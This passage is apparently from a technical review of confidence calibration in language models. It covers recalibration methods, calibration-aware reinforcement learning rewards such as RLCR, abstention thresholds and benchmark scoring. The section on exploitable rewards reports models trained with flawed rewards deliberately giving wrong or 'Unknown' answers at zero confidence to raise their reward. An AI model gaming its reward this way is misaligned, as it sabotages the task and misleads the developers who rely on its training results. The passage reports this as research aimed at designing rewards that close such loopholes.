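On arithmetic, by contrast, the same Qwen model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test topic was multiplication by a single digit, and the training topics included multiplication by larger numbers and addition of single digits. The test questions therefore resembled the training questions much more closely than in the other datasets.

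To check whether this similarity was the cause, Yax and colleagues tested every model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic questions, but on academic and medical questions they followed consistency more closely. The researchers then used a separate model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar training questions. The farther away a question was, the more the predicted accuracy tended to follow consistency instead of true accuracy.

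Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but for academic and medical subjects this did not carry over to the test topics. When Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network, most of the accuracy tracking on arithmetic disappeared but the consistency tracking remained. So the probe was not merely copying how concentrated the answer probabilities were at the end of the network, where they are easy to read.

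Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge. The model has information about its own answer probabilities on any question, even if no one has ever marked its answers on that subject. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, which an observer might gain by watching the model answer many arithmetic problems. Regular feedback may give bridge players and weather forecasters third-person knowledge about themselves, which would explain why they are less overconfident than most people.

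They suspect that a model cannot detect some of its consistent errors from the inside, because false beliefs learned from its training text can produce the same internal signal as true ones. The experiment doesn't prove this, since it used small, compressed models and multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, which might expose some errors. Confidence that follows consistency can also still be informative about accuracy. On the medical questions, the Qwen model's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, because most of its consistent answers were right.

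### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

A model can also answer confidently because it recognizes the subject of a question, even when it does not know the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognizable concept, and tracked how some features strengthen or weaken others.

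"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead the model to say it can't answer, and these are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about a well-known person such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress the default features, and the model names basketball as his sport. If it is about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name, the default features stay active and the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names during the question about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

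The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model had too little information about his papers to name one. They studied only one model and report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

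A model can recognize a name without answering questions about it consistently. A familiar name could suppress "I don't know" even if the model would name a different paper each time someone asked. Repeated sampling would reveal this error.

### Six models and three exam answers

Larger and newer models can also be consistently misled. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers on what happiness is, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and state their confidence. The task was designed to mislead. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and the oldest writer's was a casual one about hockey tickets.

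The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which the models had no information about the texts' origins. The correlations between confidence and correctness also include sessions with three other versions of the instructions.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
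| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the connection was weak. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, confidence had no detectable relationship to correctness, and the other three models were more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its confidence in individual answers did not help identify which were right. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence hardly varied, so it could not have separated right answers from wrong ones well.

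The three least accurate models did no better than chance, which is one in three, but their errors were systematic. They assigned the 17-year-old's text to an adult in 81 to 90 percent of sessions, compared with 67 percent expected from random matching. Lee attributes this to a tendency to treat formal, hedged writing as a sign of age.

The negative correlations resemble those that Koriat found on misleading questions, and for the same reason they are weak evidence of how these models' confidence behaves on ordinary tasks. The study used only three texts on one topic, and the models had to use each label exactly once, so one mistake always caused another. Lee's significance tests don't account for this dependence, so the weaker correlations, including Claude's, are less certain than they appear.

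After each session in three of the versions, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, although it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. The sessions were separate, so it could not learn from these explanations. Even so, the explanations show that a model's ability to describe a mistake afterwards is poor evidence that its earlier confidence tracked its accuracy.

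## Correcting miscalibrated confidence

A person can correct a system's miscalibrated confidence by adjusting the numbers it reports or by retraining it. Adjusting the numbers takes far fewer resources. It requires a calibration set of questions with known answers that weren't used in training, and a rule that maps each original confidence to a corrected one. Dawid's objection that recalibration is incoherent applies to forecasters that correct themselves, so it doesn't rule out a person correcting a machine's output.

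### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each option. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. In 2017, Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a correction for neural networks. It first divides every logit z by the same number T, the temperature:

corrected probability of option k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T),

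where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the logits aren't necessary. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect.

Suppose a classifier gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the temperature is 2. The square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, so the corrected confidence is 0.949 / (0.949 + 0.316) = 0.75. Odds of 9 to 1 have become 3 to 1.

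The usual way to choose T is to minimize the logarithmic loss on the calibration set, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. If a classifier gives one of two options 90 percent on every question and is right 75 percent of the time, the best temperature is 2. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the correction raises every confidence to 100 percent. Even a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake. One safeguard is to rule out temperatures below 1.

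Mattei and Loureiro trace the formula to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Chatbots apply it to each next word, but their users adjust the temperature by hand to vary the text, without using any measure of accuracy.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

With two options, temperature scaling can never move a confidence from one side of 50 percent to the other. It would have been useless for the 87 conjectures, where the model always stated at least 50 percent and solved about 10 percent. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling after John Platt's 1999 paper, adds a second parameter. It works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

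corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that, for two options, temperature scaling is the special case in which b is 0. For the conjectures, a = 1 and b = −2.8 would have turned 50 percent into 6, 62 into 9 and 90 into 35, and brought the average confidence close to the true success rate. A stated confidence of 100 percent has infinite log-odds, so anyone applying the method to a chatbot's percentages must first replace 100 with something like 99.5.

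Isotonic regression assumes no formula, only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. Among all the curves that rise in steps, it finds the one with the smallest squared error. To do this, it starts from the share of right answers at each confidence and merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order. Here is an invented example with 50 answers at each confidence:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Share right | Corrected confidence |
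|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 25 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Guo and colleagues compared several corrections on 19 combinations of network and task. Temperature scaling did best on most of the image tasks. For a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, it cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.050. On film reviews, isotonic regression did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.017 against 0.018 for temperature scaling. A more flexible version of Platt scaling, with about 10,000 parameters for the 100 classes, raised the ECE on the photographs to 0.255, because it fitted chance features of the 5,000 calibration images.

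There is no agreed minimum amount of labelled data. Guo and colleagues used between 872 and 25,000 examples. Sampling error gives a rough guide. If accuracy is near 75 percent, 200 answers are enough to estimate it to within about 6 percentage points, and 1,000 to within about 3.

- **Temperature scaling** uses every answer to estimate one number, so a few hundred answers are enough to correct a large error.
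- **Platt scaling** estimates a slope and a shift. It needs somewhat more answers, spread over a range of confidences.
- **Isotonic regression** estimates each step separately. With ten steps, 1,000 answers leave 100 per step and an error of about 8 points, so it is better to have several thousand.

All three need more data if the system is rarely wrong, because the calibration set must contain enough mistakes.

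### What a single curve cannot change

Each of these methods passes confidence through one rising curve, so an answer that had higher confidence than another before the correction never has lower confidence afterwards. The AUROC therefore stays the same, apart from small changes where isotonic regression creates ties. In the breakdown of the Brier score, the curve can remove miscalibration but can't add discrimination.

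A single recalibration curve cannot correct opposite errors at the same stated confidence. Suppose a system states 80 percent confidence on many questions, and is right on 60 percent of the hard ones and 95 percent of the easy ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the curve changes 80 percent to about 78 percent, which is too high for the hard questions and too low for the easy ones. Separate curves would help, but they require labelled data for each kind of question and a way to tell the two kinds apart in advance.

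With three or more options, temperature scaling can change which of two questions a system answers more confidently, because its effect depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Suppose the options have probabilities of 60, 40 and 0 percent on one question, and 62, 19 and 19 percent on another. At a temperature of 2, the leading answers get 55 and 47 percent respectively, so their order reverses. The order of the options within each question never changes, so the system still gives the same answers.

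### Why ordinary rewards leave doubt out

Retraining can change which answers get high confidence, but only if the training encourages the model to report doubt. Many language models learn to reason by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. In maths and programming, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

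With this reward, an answer that has probability p of being right scores p on average, whatever confidence the model attaches to it. So a model that always gives 99 percent confidence scores as well as an equally accurate one whose confidence reflects its uncertainty. Guessing also scores higher on average than answering "I don't know", as it does on most benchmarks. Unlike the loss used to train base models, this reward does not penalize overconfidence.

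Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence q with each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = c − (q − c)².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
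| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

An answer with a chance p of being right earns 1 point with probability p, minus the expected Brier penalty. By the algebra that proved the Brier score proper, that penalty is (p − q)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)².

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence q = p, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and another has a 30 percent chance, honest reports give expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming 90 percent confidence in the first answer reduces its expected reward to 0.27.

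### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Many similar rewards lack this second property. If the reward is only the squared-error penalty, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0 percent confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

Adding a point for right answers doesn't fix every score. With the logarithmic score, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An honest report then has an expected reward of

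p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An answer that is sure to be wrong scores 0, but one with an even chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model therefore scores higher by deliberately answering wrongly unless it has at least a 65 percent chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because the penalty for being right with low confidence has no limit.

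*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test of whether a reward that already favours honest confidence also encourages deliberate mistakes. The reward passes if a right answer receives at least as much as a wrong one as stated confidence approaches zero. RLCR's reward just passes, since both answers receive 0 at zero confidence. If the squared error counts double, a right answer at zero confidence receives −1 while a wrong one still receives 0, and deliberate mistakes then bring more reward than honest attempts whenever the chance of being right is below 50 percent.

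A reward can penalize confident mistakes without limit and still give a model no incentive to answer wrongly. One example is a reward of q for right answers and q + ln(1 − q) for wrong ones, where q is the model's stated confidence. The logarithmic score also meets this condition if it has a weight of about a fifth and the model may state only confidences between about 0.5 and 99.5 percent.

Models sometimes exploit faulty rewards. Damani and colleagues built a guessing game with five options in which the right answer was usually very uncertain. A model trained with the logarithmic reward gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while one trained with RLCR's reward reached 34 percent accuracy. But on ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic reward led to 59.5 percent accuracy, slightly below the 62.1 percent with RLCR.

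Tan and colleagues did find exploitation on realistic questions. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on factual questions, after removing two source texts at random from each. These were its accuracies:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Squared error counted double | 53% | 23% | 10% |
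| Logarithmic | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The relative losses were largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts, and the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult maths problems, both exploitable rewards reduced accuracy to zero, while RLCR's reward lowered it by about 2 points. On an easier maths set, the exploitable rewards lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, so a developer who evaluated the model only on easy problems might miss the fault. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee good training. The reward with the unlimited penalty for confident mistakes passes it, but cut accuracy on the easier problems in the difficult set from 53 to 33 percent.

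### How well RLCR works

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a probability.

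The experiments compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a second language model trained to judge whether the first model's answers were right. The unfamiliar questions came from six other datasets, including trivia, maths and graduate-level science.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
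| Ordinary training and a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's gain in AUROC matters more than its drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. The ordinary model's confidence on HotpotQA did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so no recalibration curve could have raised its AUROC. But replacing every confidence value with 63 percent would have brought the ECE close to zero without any retraining, and the Brier score to about 0.23, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

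An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The model's confidences in competing answers to these questions also tended to add up to more than 100 percent, which is incoherent.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 and its replies were less than half as long. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

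Results vary between models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. In the maths tests in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), accuracy was 0.6 and 2 points lower with RLCR than with ordinary training for two Qwen models, but more than 7 points lower for a Llama model (52.1 percent compared with 59.5). The proof establishes that the reward is highest for a model that gives its best answers with calibrated confidence, but not that training will produce such a model.

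Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It penalizes any gap between that confidence and the model's confidence in its answer when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. For the Llama model, this recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and cut the ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.28 to 0.19. But the extra penalties encourage the model to understate its confidence. If they had the same weight as the squared error, a model with a 50 percent chance of being right would do best by stating 40 percent confidence in its answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from lowering confidence in general, which helps only where the model would otherwise be overconfident.

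### Stated confidence that collapses to a few values

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before any such training. Fewer than 5 percent of the replies stated a confidence below 50 percent, and high confidence was just as dominant among wrong answers.

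The training pressure to make a particular number more or less common is provably proportional to how often the model already writes it. If a model writes "95" in 99 of 100 replies, training has almost no chance to reinforce "40", even if "40" would get a higher reward. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. The model shifted between a few numbers it used often until its average confidence was about right. Its accuracy was 39 percent lower on one maths set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 percent lower.

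To correct this, they add a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which average 0.6 over all 50. The training examples include every target value equally often, so the model learns to use the whole scale. It learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

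With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar questions. Its AUROC on maths rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Calibration error and AUROC also improved for the four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Reading confidence without asking for a number

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid written numbers. They add two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis, they read the probabilities of these two tokens as the next one:

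confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

This value can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and reading it involves no random sampling. Training can adjust it directly to reduce its squared error, whereas a confidence number that the model writes out is trained only through a reward given afterwards. The method, called CREDO, also gives more weight in training to answers whose outcome differs most from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on maths, with one training run per method.

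| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated number | 72% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR, stated number | 68% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| Ordinary training, separate confidence output | 70% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | 75% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

The third method trains an extra output to predict whether each answer is right, without letting this training affect how the model learns to answer. This addition accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. CREDO's results depend on both its two tokens and the direct training. When Fan and colleagues trained the tokens through a reward alone, the ECE was 0.262. When they kept the direct training but applied it to the probabilities of written digits, the ECE was 0.251 and the AUROC fell to 0.671.

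Averaging can also improve the confidence scores a model writes, without retraining. Fan and colleagues averaged all the scores the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the single score it wrote. For the ordinary model on maths, this raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 across three training runs. The ECE barely changed, but a correction curve could lower it.

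*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses those probabilities for training. Its loss weights the squared error of each percentage from 0 to 100 by the model's probability of writing that percentage. The loss requires only a record of which answers were right. On five question sets, the average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model.

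### Choosing between conversion and retraining

The AUROC is the best place to start. If it is well above 0.5 and the reliability diagram shows consistent overconfidence or underconfidence, a recalibration curve is probably enough to correct it. Temperature or Platt scaling suits a few hundred labelled answers, and isotonic regression suits several thousand. A curve is also the only one of these corrections available to users of a company's chatbot who can't retrain it.

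If the AUROC is close to 0.5, no recalibration curve will make the confidence useful. Another signal, such as agreement among several answers, is worth trying first. The remaining options are to train a separate estimator of correctness or retrain the model itself.

A separate estimator leaves the model's answers unchanged, and on familiar questions it is often better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Lee and Lee's maths tests, its AUROC was 0.72 for one Qwen model and 0.83 for the other, compared with 0.58 and 0.76 for RLCR. On unfamiliar questions RLCR did better, scoring 0.54 and 0.66 against the estimator's 0.51 and 0.57. Retraining is therefore more attractive for a general assistant than for a system that handles one kind of question. However, retraining has a limited advantage on new subjects, because even confidence trained on accuracy can end up tracking consistency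 there.

A developer can also combine the two kinds of correction by retraining a model and then fitting a curve to its new confidence, using questions from the setting where people will use the model. Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration questions and later ones come from the same source, so a curve fitted to trivia may be wrong for medical questions. Further training can change the model's confidence, so each new version needs a new curve, tested on questions not used to fit it.

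## Deciding when to answer and when to abstain

Someone who has measured and corrected a system's confidence still has to decide which answers to accept and when the system should abstain. The decision depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with how useful a right one would be. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970, and the basic rule can be derived in two lines of algebra.

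### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive exactly when p > L / (1 + L).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the other end. They choose a threshold t and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t). The expected score is then

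p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t).

Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when confidence exceeds the threshold t, provided that the confidence is the true probability of being right. A threshold of 50 percent corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent to 3 points, 90 percent to 9 and 99 percent to 99. (The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 75 percent as 2.) A hospital that accepts only diagnoses with at least 90 percent confidence acts as if one wrong diagnosis cancels out nine right ones.

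### Coverage and selective risk

For a system that sometimes abstains, coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too.

Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, 200 each at confidences of 95, 85, 70, 50 and 30 percent. The table shows the results as the threshold falls to include each group in turn. The last column gives the total score if each wrong answer loses 3 points.

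| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 5% | +160 |
| 85% | 40% | 10% | +240 |
| 70% | 60% | 17% | +200 |
| 50% | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| 30% | 100% | 34% | −360 |

The second and third columns are points on the risk-coverage curve, which here rises from 5 percent on the left to 34 percent at full coverage. Selective risk at full coverage is the overall error rate, so the curve for any other confidence signal on the same answers would end at the same point. A signal unrelated to accuracy would give a flat line at 34 percent. A signal that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would give a curve that stays at zero up to 66 percent coverage and then rises.

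The score peaks at 40 percent coverage, as the rule predicts for a threshold of 75 percent. A manager who only requires that at most 25 percent of the answers be wrong could accept everything down to 50 percent confidence. The extra 400 answers would lose 240 points, but the overall error rate would stay within the limit because the first 400 have a low error rate. Capping the error rate can therefore lead to a quite different threshold from penalizing each error.

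### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, so the threshold for answering is 75 percent confidence. A model states 90 percent confidence on 400 questions but gets only 70 percent of them right. If its stated confidence were accurate, it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per answer, or 240 points in all. Instead, it gets 280 right and 120 wrong and scores 280 − 360 = −80 points, compared with 0 if it had abstained on every question.

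This is easy to fix if the model's confidence still ranks its answers well. Suppose it also states 97 percent on 200 other questions and gets 85 percent of those right. These answers earn 170 − 90 = 80 points, so the total over all 600 questions is 0. Raising the threshold on stated confidence from 75 to 95 percent makes the model abstain on the 400 questions that lose points overall, and keeps the 80 points. Recalibrating the stated confidence and leaving the threshold at 75 percent would have the same effect.

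A confidence threshold doesn't help if the answers given with more confidence are no more likely to be right. If the model is right 70 percent of the time at every level of stated confidence, each accepted answer loses 0.2 points on average, so the best choice is to accept none. If it were right 80 percent of the time at every level, the best choice would be to accept all of them.

Perfect calibration doesn't prevent this. A model that states 60 percent confidence on all 400 questions and gets 240 right is calibrated, but with a threshold of 75 percent it never answers and scores 0. Another model might also get 240 right while stating 95 percent on half of the questions and 25 percent on the other half, with calibration at both levels. It would answer only the 200 questions at 95 percent, gaining 190 points for right answers and losing 30 for the 10 wrong ones, for a score of 160.

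The two failures can also occur together. In the study of 87 open conjectures, a 50 percent threshold would have accepted every problem, although the model solved only 9, and its ability to rank the problems was uncertain.

### Why calibrated base models still make things up

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They explain why training on text produces such errors even if every statement in the text is true.

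Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if the training text states it. The text mentions some people's birthdays many times, others once and most never. A base model imitates the text, so it states birthdays about as often as the text does, even for people whose birthdays never appeared there. For these people it can only spread its probability over the 365 dates, so the date it picks is wrong 364 times out of 365.

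According to an estimate by Alan Turing, the share of examples that occur exactly once in a random sample is roughly the chance that the next example will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then about 20 percent of the birthday facts in further text of the same kind will concern people absent from the training text. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. By contrast, models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear in the text many times.

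The exact theorem has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays E is 364. With s = 0.2, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the bound is 0.18. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

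A broader theorem in the same paper compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose there are E possible false statements and V true ones. We can turn any language model into a classifier by labelling a statement "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Half of the statements used to test the classifier are true, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and the other half are false, picked at random.

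- **False statements labelled true:** each makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, at least twice as much.
- **True statements labelled false:** each has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they can take up at most V/E of the model's output. A calibrated model gives statements below the cut-off the same total probability as the training text does, so the remainder must go to false statements.

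Adding the two cases gives

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

When nobody can tell true statements from false ones, as with birthdays absent from the training text, the misclassification rate and the error rate are both high.

In these formulas, "calibrated" means that the model and the training text assign the same total probability to the statements above the cut-off. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small because training removes errors this easy to correct, which is also why base models tend to have calibrated confidence.

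A model can make frequent errors and still have calibrated confidence. For example, a base model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates correctly gives each one about 0.3 percent. It still writes a date because it imitates text, and a threshold on its confidence would replace that date with "I don't know".

The single-occurrence bound does not explain every kind of invention. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though a real title usually appears many times. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that these errors come from how neural networks store titles, since a simple database would do better.

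### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which in effect sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but possibly less than for an answer with factual errors. Developers choose models and training methods by their scores, so the scoring affects how models behave.

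They illustrate this with two OpenAI models on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. The first three rows come from the Nature paper, and the last two follow from them.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Selective risk | 57% | 79% |
| Net score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When told that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini also guessed on almost every question, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini.

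Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests for false answers won't solve this, because developers pay more attention to the main benchmarks. They propose writing the scoring rule into each question on those benchmarks instead. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and would list the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

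Error penalties are an old idea, and some national exams use them. The proposal's new part is telling the model the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a high one favors cautious models and a low one favors bold models. If the question states it, one model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at different penalties, without asking the model for a probability.

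The Nature paper tests whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

| | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Same, with safeguard | Net score, penalty of 1 stated | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
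| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares about accuracy would leave it out, but it raises every model's net score when the penalty is stated in the question.

### Objections to stating the threshold

Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the objection that users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A model that does well when a test states the threshold might still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. They also admit that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess…", and that a long text can contain several errors of different sizes.

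It is also uncertain how well models can follow a stated threshold. In the Nature experiment, the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all but one case, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), Wu and colleagues had earlier tried to train this ability by putting different confidence targets in the prompt, but their method did not produce distinct behaviour for different targets. The paper proposes another training method.

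Other critics hold that false answers are inevitable in any language model. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* replies that models can abstain when they are uncertain. The 2025 paper gives a deliberately simple example of a program that uses a question database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program never makes anything up but can answer very little, so the example proves that errors are avoidable without showing how much coverage a useful assistant would have to give up.

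OpenAI argues that better models and web search will not remove the need to abstain, because some questions have no available answer. It concludes that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, and that a test that gives no credit for abstaining will still reward guessing on those questions.

### AA-Omniscience

One prominent benchmark does penalize errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by the company Artificial Analysis that began with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The main score is

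net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, and partly right answers and abstentions score zero, so the scoring implies a confidence threshold of one half. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they do not state the penalty, so a model cannot work out the threshold from them.

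The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

This formula excludes right answers. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on the questions it doesn't get right, and it can be much higher than the error rate among the model's answers.

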